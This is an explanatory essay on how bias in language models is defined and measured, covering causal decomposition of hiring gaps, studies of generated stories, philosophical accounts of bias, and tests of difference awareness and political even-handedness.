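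Simple prompts can also make a model look fairer than it would be in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias with hiring prompts that told models not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black over White and female over male candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications that did not reveal the bias.

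With the names removed, mentioning Morehouse College, which has a mostly Black student body, still affected decisions. A college also signals prestige and region, so this edit is another compound treatment. To check whether race mattered, Karvonen and Marks identified patterns of activity inside the open models that distinguished Black from White people in an unrelated set of examples. Neutralising these patterns considerably reduced the effect of the college. This is better evidence that the models were responding to race than the change of college alone, but a company can't run this check on a model it can only reach through a chat interface.

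## Splitting a group gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects

In the hiring example, the model invites 64% of the men and 46% of the women. Swapping names and pronouns can show how much of this 18-point gap comes from the model's response to gender cues, but it leaves the rest unexplained. With a causal diagram, an analyst can divide up the whole gap. Suppose that gender affects invitations only directly and through experience. Two steps then turn the women's figure into the men's:

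- Women keep their own experience but get the men's invitation rates. Their figure rises from 46% to 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%, so the direct effect is 10 points.
- Women also get the men's experience. Their figure rises to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%, so the indirect effect is 8 points.

The direct and indirect effects account for the whole gap, so there is no spurious effect. There would be one if, for example, the women who applied were younger than the men and the model preferred older applicants.

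A spurious effect can account for an entire gap. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, imagine a company that hires only people with higher education, in a society where education makes people less religious. Believers and non-believers get jobs at different rates, but religion has no effect on hiring, so the usual measures of direct, indirect and total effects are all zero. A court that saw only the gap could not tell this company from one that rejects believers outright. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, show that purely statistical measures can't separate such mechanisms even with an unlimited number of cases.

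Y is the invitation and W is the applicant's experience. Y(man, W(woman)) is the outcome for an applicant if the model treated them as a man but they had the experience they would have as a woman. The bar means "averaged over this group".

direct = E[Y(man, W(woman)) | women] − E[Y(woman, W(woman)) | women] = 56 − 46 = 10

indirect = E[Y(man, W(man)) | women] − E[Y(man, W(woman)) | women] = 64 − 56 = 8

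spurious = E[Y(man, W(man)) | men] − E[Y(man, W(man)) | women] = 64 − 64 = 0

Each line starts where the previous one ends, so the three effects always add up to the gap. Zhang and Bareinboim define the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction and subtract them, which gives the same result.

### The order of the steps

In the hiring example, the steps could come in either order because gender makes the same 10-point difference at both levels of experience. If women first got the men's experience but kept their own invitation rates at each level, their overall rate would rise by 8 points to 54%. Giving them the men's invitation rates would then add 10 points.

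Now suppose the model invites 90% of men with long experience instead of 80%. The men's figure becomes 70% and the gap 24 points.

| Order | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Men's rates first, then men's experience | 14 | 10 |
| Men's experience first, then men's rates | 16 | 8 |

Both splits are correct. Long experience now helps men more than women, and the order determines which effect includes the extra benefit. If we measure both effects from the women's actual situation, they come to 14 and 8, which leaves 2 points of the gap unassigned. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) notes that effects measured this way add up to the total effect in linear models, where such interactions don't occur.

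*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives an extreme case. A patient takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if we hold his aspirin at zero, its level without the drug, but it has one if we give him aspirin whether or not he takes the drug. Pearl calls the first quantity the natural direct effect and the second a controlled direct effect. The effects in the hiring example are natural ones, because women keep the experience they actually have.

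Pearl also suggests using the indirect effect to predict the gap that would remain if a law stopped employers from finding out an applicant's gender. In the changed example, the predicted gap is 8 points if the employer starts treating everyone as it now treats women, and 10 if it treats everyone as it now treats men, but an employer who can't see gender might do neither. *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (2023) criticises this use of Pearl's measure and concludes that the existing measures of indirect effects suit only some cases.

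### When the model also invents the people

A hiring model that reads real applications makes only the decision, since the applicants' gender, age and experience are already given. A language model that writes a story about a job applicant generates these details as well as the decision, and its stories may link gender with experience more strongly than real careers do. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) extends the decomposition to this case.

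The method starts with real data and, in three steps, replaces the world's mechanisms with the model's. A mechanism is the equation for one variable in the causal diagram. The model first supplies only the outcome, then also the mediators, and finally also the groups and their background characteristics. The analyst recalculates the three effects after each step.

Suppose the expert panel's decisions represent real-world decisions. The experts invite 75% of applicants with long experience and 30% of the others, whatever their gender. Suppose also that when the model generates applicants, 70% of the men and 30% of the women have long experience.

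| Who decides, and about whom | Direct | Indirect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, real applicants | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Model, real applicants | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Model, with experience it invented | 10 | 16 | 26 |

The gap grows by 17 points, 9 from the model's decisions and 8 from the careers it invented. This diagram has no background characteristics, so the final replacement would change nothing.

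Plečko's theorem states this in general. With 0 for the real data and 1, 2 and 3 for the three replacements,

gap₃ − gap₀ = (direct₃ − direct₀) + (indirect₃ − indirect₀) + (spurious₃ − spurious₀)

and each bracket splits again, for example

direct₃ − direct₀ = (direct₁ − direct₀) + (direct₂ − direct₁) + (direct₃ − direct₂)

For an ordinary classifier, only the first of these three terms can be nonzero. The theorem follows from simple algebra because the intermediate terms cancel. As with the steps in the hiring example, a different order of replacement could give a different split. Plečko chose this order partly for convenience, because the analyst can copy real values into the prompt and let the model fill in the rest.

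### What the calculation assumes

The harder part is estimating averages such as E[Y(man, W(woman)) | women], which describe situations that nobody has observed. Plečko shows that, if the diagram is right, each of them equals

Σ P(z | group A) × P(w | group B, z) × E[Y | group C, z, w]

where the sum runs over all combinations of background z and mediators w. The analyst can choose a different group for each factor, and can take each factor from the real data or from the model. With women as groups A and B and men as group C, the hiring example gives 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%, as before.

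This formula is valid only if no hidden factor affects both the mediators and the outcome, or links either of them to the group. In a study of drug use, for example, parents' wealth could affect both a person's education and their use of drugs. The data must also contain comparable people from both groups. If almost every poor person in a model's stories were Black, the stories would show little about how the model treats poor White people. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026), a follow-up, reports that a shortage of comparable cases led to an average error of 1,076 percentage points in one condition, although no real gap can exceed 100.

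The method also assumes that the model's answers behave as if they came from a fixed set of mechanisms. Plečko's prompts make this doubtful. In the first replacement, the prompt states the person's education and income, while in the second it lists them as blanks for the model to fill in. If this change of wording alters how the model links race with the outcome, the method wrongly attributes the difference to education and income.

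### Ten models and three surveys

Plečko tested the method on US survey data from 2023, with 8,192 people from each of three surveys. Two comparisons are between Black or Hispanic people and White people, and the third is between employed women and men. The table gives the real effects in percentage points with 95% intervals. A positive number means the outcome is more common among minorities or women.

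| Outcome | Mediators | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use | Education, income | −3.8 ± 1.8 | +0.2 ± 0.7 | +1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Diabetes | Education, income, body mass index, exercise | +5.7 ± 2.0 | +2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Earning under $50,000 | Education, hours, type of employer | +10.4 ± 1.9 | +0.3 ± 1.3 | +0.5 ± 2.7 |

The spurious effects on marijuana use and diabetes come from age. The minority respondents were younger on average, and younger people use more marijuana and have less diabetes.

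The ten models were open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek, Ministral and Phi families. Plečko left out closed models because of the cost. Each model wrote a short story about a person, using some facts from the prompt, and had to fill in the others. For example, the prompt might describe a White woman aged 30 to 34 and ask for a story that mentions her education, income and marijuana use. Llama 3.3 70B then read each story and picked the matching survey category. In a check of 140 items, it agreed with a human reader on 96.4% of the items that the story made clear.

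This produced 27 effects for each model, covering three kinds of effect in three surveys after each of three replacements. Plečko compared each effect with the real one and classed it as amplified if it had the same sign but was larger, dampened if it had the same sign but was smaller, and reversed if the sign changed. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the effects were amplified and 7% to 44% were reversed. Qwen 3.5 27B had the most reversals, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B was one of the two models with the fewest. Models from the same family were no more alike than expected by chance.

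These shares are a rough guide at best. Three of the nine real effects are too small to distinguish from zero, so whether a model "reverses" them is largely luck. The classes also don't account for the size of a change or the uncertainty in the model's own effect. Plečko describes the percentages as shares of the effects that put minorities or women at a disadvantage, but they work out only with a total of 27, which includes the two kinds of effect in the minorities' favour.

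### Gemma 3 27B and marijuana

The results for a single model are more informative. This table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B for each of the three replacements in the marijuana data. The last column is the sum of the three effects.

| Source of the data | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | −3.8 ± 1.8 | +0.2 ± 0.7 | +1.8 ± 1.0 | −1.8 |
| Gemma supplies marijuana use | −1.8 ± 2.7 | −1.1 ± 1.2 | about +3.7 | +0.8 |
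| Gemma also supplies education and income | +4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.4 ± 1.8 | +6.7 ± 3.2 | +10.6 |
| Gemma supplies everything | −1.0 ± 8.3 | +1.0 ± 4.9 | +5.8 ± 8.9 | +5.8 |

In the survey, minorities are less likely to use marijuana than White people of the same age, sex, education and income, so the direct effect is negative. When Gemma supplied the values for education, income and marijuana use, the direct effect became positive and the overall gap rose to more than 10 points. Plečko concludes that the model encodes a stereotype of minorities as marijuana users.

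The evidence for this is mixed, because the direct effect is significantly positive in only one of the three conditions. When Gemma received a person's real education and income and supplied only their marijuana use, the effect was still slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero. When it supplied everything, the interval was too wide to show much.

Most of the reversal came from replacing education and income, which moved the direct effect by 6.1 points. A direct effect compares people with the same education and income, then averages those comparisons. If race makes more difference at some levels of income than at others, the average depends on how many people are at each level. Likewise, the direct effect in the changed hiring example was 14 points with the women's experience and 16 with the men's. The change in the prompt may also have contributed.

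A dampened effect isn't necessarily an improvement, as the results for Qwen 3.5 27B show. When Qwen supplied only the diabetes diagnosis, the direct effect of race fell from 5.7 points to 0.2, so similar people in its stories had about the same risk whatever their race. But a doctor estimating a patient's risk may need the original difference if it reflects real causes that the survey didn't measure. When Qwen supplied everything, the direct effect was −1.8 and the indirect effect −6.3, both significant, so its invented White people had the higher risk on both paths.

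### How far to trust the numbers

The direct effect depends on which mediators the analyst includes. The income diagram has no variable for occupation, so if women more often work in low-paid occupations, the effect of that difference on income is included in the 10.4-point direct effect. The number therefore doesn't measure how much employers underpay women for the same work. The comparison also depends on honest survey answers. If members of one group are less willing to admit to drug use, a model that matches their true behaviour will look biased.

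The model's side of the comparison is even less certain, because its apparent knowledge of a population depends on how researchers ask. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested how closely models reproduce such statistics. A score of 0 meant no better than guessing, and 100 meant indistinguishable from the survey. In one method, the researchers asked a model questions such as whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and read off the probability it assigned to each answer. The best average score on the simpler tasks was 22. When they asked the model to state the probability instead, it was 41. The same model can therefore give two different estimates for the same population, and the stories it writes might imply a third.

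Newer models still have this problem. Okanović and colleagues had four models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, write stories without access to survey data. For the last outcome in each dataset, such as salary or diabetes, Qwen's group gaps were off by about 5 points on average and Gemma's by more than 8. For outcomes earlier in the causal order, such as income in the drug survey, asking Gemma to reason first reduced the average error from 12 points to 8.

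Researchers could avoid some of this uncertainty when the model supplies only the outcome. The prompt then contains everything else about the person, so they could use counterfactual prompts that change only the stated race, and hidden factors would not be a concern. Plečko instead compares different people and adjusts statistically for their differences. Counterfactual prompts, checked against paraphrases, would better measure the 10 points in the hiring example.

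The decomposition also measures the other 8 points, which come from experience and would remain even if the model did not respond to gender. It is most useful when a model generates fictional people, for example as test data for other software, because those people have no real applications to edit.

### Removing some effects and keeping others

Okanović and colleagues use the same decomposition to remove effects from generated stories. Their program adjusts the survey data so that the chosen effects disappear, draws a person from the adjusted data and tells the language model to write a story about that person. When they removed all three kinds of effect, the remaining group gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 of their main comparisons. This is little evidence about the models' own associations, since the models only wrote up facts that the program supplied.

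A user can also exempt a path they consider justified, which Okanović and colleagues compare to "business necessity" in discrimination law. In the researchers' artificial population, women have less education than men and are 9.3 percentage points more likely to earn under $50,000. When the researchers exempted every path through education and removed all other effects, a gap of about 4.2 percentage points remained. They describe choosing exemptions as a substantive judgment that requires expertise and attention to the groups affected.

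## Where the standard comes from, and whether one definition can cover all cases

Exempting education from a causal decomposition means choosing a standard of fairness, and every other charge of bias depends on a similar choice. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) define bias this way, writing that it "simply refers to deviation from a standard". The standard can be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind, so the same system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another.

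One of their examples is a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh. The car may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh traffic, but it is biased towards local driving customs relative to traffic across the United States, where its developers want people to use it.

Standards can also conflict. Suppose a hospital uses a program to distribute care, and the present distribution is unjust. Danks and London suggest that developers might train the program on data that show the distribution they want. This would give it a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. A self-driving car that protects its passengers first is morally biased if all lives should count equally, but not if a car may give its own passengers extra weight. Danks and London conclude that an accusation of bias is uninformative unless the accuser names the standard and explains why departing from it is objectionable.

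Their definition covers statistical, cognitive, implicit and causal bias, but it also covers much that nobody would call bias. Waters and Honenberger (2025) point out in *AI biases as asymmetries* that every crime deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, and that an athlete who fails a tryout deviates from the standard for joining the team.

### Systematic departures and broken symmetries

Kelly (2022), in the philosophical book *Bias*, defines an objectionable bias more narrowly, as a systematic departure from an objective norm or standard of correctness. This excludes random mistakes. Kelly adds that typical biases break a symmetry, meaning a requirement to treat like cases alike in some relevant respect. For example, a fair coin is as likely to land heads as tails, and a fair admissions policy gives equally qualified applicants the same chance whatever their race.

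Kelly acknowledges that we wouldn't normally call a person biased for always mispronouncing certain words or always making the same mistake in long division, even though both are systematic departures from a standard. He answers that he aims to give an "explication" of the concept, not to capture every use of the word. An explication sharpens a concept, keeping what matters for theory, and may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

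Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a critical review of Kelly's book, argues that the mismatch is not marginal, because the definition turns every habitual error of logic into a bias. The reviewer describes a basketball referee who always calls a foul on the player with the ball when a defender steps sideways into that player's path, although the foul is the defender's. He departs from the rules systematically, so he is biased under Kelly's definition. The reviewer thinks he is merely incompetent, because he favours neither team.

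A statistician could call the referee biased because he counts too many fouls by players with the ball. The reviewer means instead that the referee doesn't favour either team. Both descriptions are correct, and they differ in whether the referee's errors or his treatment of the two teams should balance. The symmetry in Kelly's account is therefore more informative than the systematic departure.

Philosophers also disagree about whether calling something "biased" is always a criticism. Kelly distinguishes a critical sense from a neutral one, as in "a biased coin". Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that the neutral sense exists and argues that appealing to it doesn't answer the counterexamples to Kelly's account. Kelly replied to his critics in *In Defense of Bias* (2025). The dispute matters to researchers who publish bias scores, because readers may take a score meant as a description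 to be an accusation.

In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) defends a rival account that leaves norms out of the definition. On this view, a bias is whatever leads a system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, a shaded circle on a page could show a bump, a hollow or a flat disc. People usually see a bump or a hollow because their visual system assumes that light comes from above. The assumption is usually correct, and without one like it they could not settle on an interpretation.

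Johnson illustrates the same idea with a woman named Mary, who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. The first evaluator has written books claiming that women are worse at abstract thinking. The second professes equality but finds Mary unsuitable for reasons the evaluator couldn't defend if questioned. The third is a computer program trained on data about past students' careers. All three move from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable", but by different mechanisms.

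This account suits language models because it doesn't require them to have beliefs or attitudes, and it also covers inductive bias. But it puts the assumption about light and the judgment about Mary in the same category, so, as Johnson acknowledges, we need a further theory to tell good biases from bad ones. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, suggests that bad biases are bad because they operate in the wrong contexts, but we still have to decide which contexts are wrong.

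### The four definitions in one scheme

Waters and Honenberger apply Kelly's idea to AI. They define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard" and add that many such violations are harmless. They argue that a bias is objectionable for one or more of three reasons: it makes a system inaccurate, treats people unfairly, or departs from a sound way of processing information, such as the rules of logic. The four definitions fit this scheme roughly as follows.

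| Definition | What should balance or stay the same | Usual objection |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical bias | Errors above and below the target value | Inaccuracy |
| Cognitive bias | The answer, when only an irrelevant feature changes | Faulty process |
| Implicit bias | The traits associated with each group | Unfairness |
| Causal bias | The decision, when only the person's group changes | Unfairness |

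Statistical bias fits the idea of bias as asymmetry well. In the example of two coin tosses, only the unbiased estimator's errors balance around the true variance. But Waters and Honenberger also count any mismatch between a program's transcript and the spoken words as an asymmetry. That is too loose, because it would count random errors as biases and erase the distinction between bias and variance.

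Framing and anchoring also violate the rule that like cases should be treated alike, but base-rate neglect is harder to fit under it. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with engineers and lawyers, two groups of participants were told different base rates and should have given different answers, but their answers were nearly the same. They therefore broke a broader rule, that a judgment should change when the relevant facts do, by the right amount, and not otherwise.

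The scheme leaves open what makes an implicit bias unfair. Waters and Honenberger find it acceptable for a model to associate "prostate" more strongly with "male" than with "female", but unacceptable for it to do the same with "doctor". Most people would agree, but the two asymmetries have the same form, and the scheme distinguishes them only by labelling one "unfair".

For causal bias, the symmetry is between two versions of the same application, one from a man and one from a woman. Disparities are harder to classify. In *Griggs*, the employer preserved one symmetry by applying the same diploma rule to everyone, but the rule broke another by excluding more Black applicants. Calling a bias an asymmetry identifies only a difference between two things, while a causal diagram shows where the unfairness entered.

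The scheme does more than rename the four definitions, because it explains why researchers who study such different faults all use the same kind of experiment, changing one thing and checking whether the result stays the same. It does not explain why a particular change should make no difference. Waters and Honenberger accept this, and offer their three reasons as a guide to which evidence and arguments to look for.

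The guide is useful because one bias can be open to several objections. Its example is a charity that promises to rank applications for food by need, but puts some districts at the bottom of the list whatever their need. The charity breaks its own procedure and may also treat people unfairly. If it rewrote the procedure to put those districts last, it would no longer be breaking the procedure, but it might still be treating people unfairly.

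### When a group difference is real

The hardest disagreements are about real group differences. Suppose a job requires a skill that a company can't observe, and 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants have it. A model that knows only an applicant's gender predicts a 60% chance for each man and a 40% chance for each woman.

These predictions are right on average for both groups, so they have no statistical bias. Bayes' rule supports using the information, so there is no cognitive bias either. But gender has a direct effect of 20 percentage points on the prediction, and people who think that effect is unjustified will see a causal bias. If the company interviews everyone above 50%, it will interview all the men and none of the women. It will make the right decision in 120 of 200 cases, compared with about 100 if it chose at random. It will reject 40 women who have the skill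 and interview 40 men who do not.

If the model ignores gender, it predicts 50% for everyone, which is 10 points too low for the men and 10 points too high for the women. Danks and London describe this as a forced choice between two biases, because using gender breaks a moral or legal standard and ignoring it breaks a statistical one. They also ask whether a company may use gender merely as a stand-in for a trait it could legitimately consider but can't measure, and say they have no definite answer.

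Using gender produces more correct decisions, but the 40 skilled women lose their chance because of what other women can do. The company never interviews them, so it would also never find out that it was wrong about them. Testing the skill directly would make the choice much easier, because gender adds little once an employer can see what an applicant can do. The dilemma is hardest when a model has little information about the individual, which is also when stereotypes had the most influence in the experiments on implicit bias.

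Yun and colleagues illustrate the general conflict with an analogy from Deery and Bailey (2022), who sort language models into four imaginary lands. In Utopia Land, a model describes the world accurately and the world is as it should be. In Disaster Land, the model is inaccurate and morally wrong. Real developers choose between Dilemma Land, where a model accurately describes an unjust world, and Fantasy Land, where it meets a moral ideal but describes the world inaccurately.

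Yun and colleagues argue that calling a model "unbiased" because it matches present statistics assumes that reproducing the present is desirable, though researchers who choose this standard often regard it as neutral. They mention researchers who compared models with Norwegian labour figures and found that the models treated gender-balanced occupations as mostly male. Those researchers had to choose the labour figures over other standards, such as equal numbers of men and women in every occupation.

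This criticism of the word "unbiased" is right, but it isn't a reason to reject the measurement. A researcher can report how much a model's output differs from the labour figures without wanting the two to match. Deciding whether they should match is a later, moral choice.

### Tests that reward different treatment

Most bias tests give a perfect score to a model that never distinguishes between groups. This makes sense when the groups should get the same answer, but some questions have different correct answers for different groups. A doctor should consider prostate cancer in a man but not in a woman born without a prostate, and US law requires men but not women to register for the draft.

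In 2025 Angelina Wang and colleagues introduced a test of what they call difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently when the context calls for it. They gave ten models the test, which has about 16,000 questions in eight scenarios. Some questions are about facts, such as the law on the draft. Others require a value judgment, such as whether calling Muslims "terrorists" does more harm than calling girls "terrorists".

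Each scenario needs questions where the groups should get different answers and questions where they should get the same one. Suppose there are 100 of each. A model that always treats groups alike gets only the second 100 right, and one that always distinguishes between them gets only the first 100 right. A third model distinguishes in 80 of the first 100 cases and in 40 of the second. It finds most of the real differences, but a third of the distinctions it draws are wrong. An ordinary bias test would record only the 40 wrong distinctions.

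Wang and colleagues found that difference awareness is separate from what ordinary fairness tests measure, and that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at it. We should expect this if developers train a model to give equal answers without teaching it when equality is appropriate. The finding also helps us interpret counterfactual prompts, since a model can be wrong to give the same answer when the gender in the prompt changes.

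The two kinds of question need different standards. Anyone can look up whom the draft law covers. For the question about insults, the researchers had to decide which answer to count as correct, and people with other views about harm could mark the same answer wrong. A low score shows that a model is mistaken if the questions are factual, but otherwise it may show only that the model disagrees with the test's designers.

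### Political even-handedness

People often disagree about the correct answer to political questions, so developers have looked for standards that don't require one. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in 2025.

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, some neutral and some slanted to the left or right. A language model then graded each answer for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to answer without good reason. The standard is an ideal of objective conversation, and each answer can fall short of it regardless of the others.

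Anthropic instead used equal treatment as its standard. It sent pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides and compared the quality of the help each side received. If a model answers a left-leaning question with good arguments for the left and a right-leaning one with equally good arguments for the right, there is no difference by this measure, although both answers could be marked down as one-sided under OpenAI's test. Anthropic also separately scored how often the model refused and whether its answers acknowledged opposing views. The second of these scores would reveal that both answers were one-sided.

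In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) used paired prompts to study how models respond to international conflicts. They wrote 61 scenarios with the help of researchers in international law. In each, one country's armed forces act against another country in a way that may violate international law, for example by committing a war crime. The paired prompt swaps the two countries and changes nothing else. Models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or defend the target.

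Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers and rated their differences from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, for a total score from 0 to 15: loaded wording, the seriousness of the harm, the depth of the argument, the legal standards applied and the assignment of responsibility. Two long answers always differ a little, so Abboud and colleagues compared 16 pairs of countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, with 16 control pairs. Half of the control pairs were fictional countries, and half were real countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

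All seven models, open models from the United States, Europe and China, treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. The difference between the two scores ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. Qwen scored 4.96 for countries in conflict or tension and 2.85 for the controls, so more than half of its apparent bias would have appeared with countries that are not in dispute. Rewording only the first sentence of a prompt also changed the answers considerably, but swapping the countries added another 1.24 points.

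For some models, much of the disparity came from refusing the task, or calling the scenario false, for only one of the two countries, which is clearly inconsistent. Differences in argument are harder to judge. A model trained on thousands of legal articles about a real conflict has more material for defending one side than it has for defending an invented country, and the two sides of a real conflict may not have equally good arguments on record. Some of the extra difference could reflect this knowledge rather than a preference for one country.

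Equal treatment also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that misstates the law in the same way for both countries still gets a perfect score.

The standard works best when the two sides are equivalent. Abboud and colleagues made them equivalent by writing the facts themselves, but nobody can do this in domestic politics. For example, giving the same support to a request to argue that vaccines cause autism and a request to argue the opposite would mislead people. Test designers therefore have to decide which disagreements have two reasonable sides. Kelly argues that our views about a topic influence whom we consider biased about it, so designers and raters with different politics may decide this differently.

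A third possible standard is public opinion. Abboud and colleagues mention OpinionQA, a 2023 benchmark that compares models' answers to survey questions with those of demographic groups. If 70% of the public supports a policy, a representative model would express support 70% of the time. An even-handed model would explain both positions equally well and keep its own opinion out of the answer. These are different goals, so a developer has to choose between them.

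### Doing without the word

*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025), published in the journal *Bioethics*, objects to how people use the word "bias" in public debate. Someone who calls an algorithm biased often demands that others repair it, compensate people or restrict its use. According to the article, such demands need a justification that reasonable people can share. But the dominant accounts of bias assume an egalitarian theory of justice and that any action that contributes to an unjust situation is itself wrong.

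The second assumption matters in the hiring example if women have less experience because of past discrimination. Some people will blame the company for passing that disadvantage on, and others will say it isn't responsible for what earlier employers did. But very few people would defend the model's 10-point preference for men over women with the same experience.

In *From Bias to Positionality*, Dave Murray-Rust and colleagues recommend the word "positionality" instead of "bias" for most uses of chatbots. The term comes from feminist theory and refers to the social position from which someone speaks. They argue that it makes sense to ask where a model's speech comes from, because people read its text as if someone were speaking and often trust it more than they should. They don't claim that the model is a person with a life of its own.

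A model's position builds up in layers, from the training text through post-training and the company's hidden instructions to the conversation itself. At each layer, who made the choices, what they intended and what happened are separate questions. For example, the makers of C4, a large collection of web text, tried to filter out harmful material, but their filter also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. A bias score for the finished model might reveal a problem with such text, but it wouldn't show that a well-meant filter caused it.

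The later layers can matter even more. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an experiment in which the framing of the prompt explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. So a single score for a model's politics is a poor predictor of what users will read.

In *Justice After Identity*, W. Russell Neuman proposes replacing the single scale of bias with a map of a model's moral commitments. Researchers would ask whose welfare the model gives weight to, whether it protects liberty even when this lowers total welfare, and whether it favours equal outcomes, a sufficient minimum, fair procedures or compensation for past injustice. They would also check whether its judgments stay the same when demographic labels change but material circumstances do not.

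One hiring program might count only experience, while another gives women extra credit because earlier employers kept them out of the trade. Each is biased by the other's standard. In Neuman's classification, the first favours a uniform procedure and the second favours compensation, and people can argue about which they prefer. However, Neuman goes too far when he writes that every allegation of bias invokes some conception of justice, because we can see that an estimate of a coin's variance is too low without a theory of justice.

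The two proposals differ on how impartial a model could be. Neuman suggests that a model trained on the writing of many different groups might approach a "view from everywhere", although he warns that it could also just average opinions or repeat the language that post-training rewards. Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that this "everywhere" is always a particular selection of texts, raters and company rules. The history of post-training supports them, since the preferences of InstructGPT's few dozen raters can't represent everyone's.

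Both proposals describe a model better than a single score does, but neither determines whether the model is biased. If the hiring model rejects a woman because of her name, knowing which perspective its output reflects does little to help her. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept the term "bias" for decisions, where a law, a protected attribute or a benchmark supplies the standard. But their claim that general use offers no alternative output to compare is too strong. Grok 4's advice to founders on dividing shares was open-ended text, and swapping the founder's gender produced a second answer to compare with the first.

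Standards from law and policy are also chosen, but they let an auditor reach a result without settling every moral question first. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for employment decisions. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate. The hiring model invites 46% of the women and 64% of the men, a ratio of 72%, which is below the threshold. The expert panel would invite 48% and 57%, a ratio of 84%, which is above it.

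An employer can answer such evidence by showing that a requirement is related to the job. Experience may be job-related, but it can't explain why the model prefers men to women with the same amount. The agencies could also have chosen a different threshold, and at nine tenths the experts' decisions would have fallen below it too.
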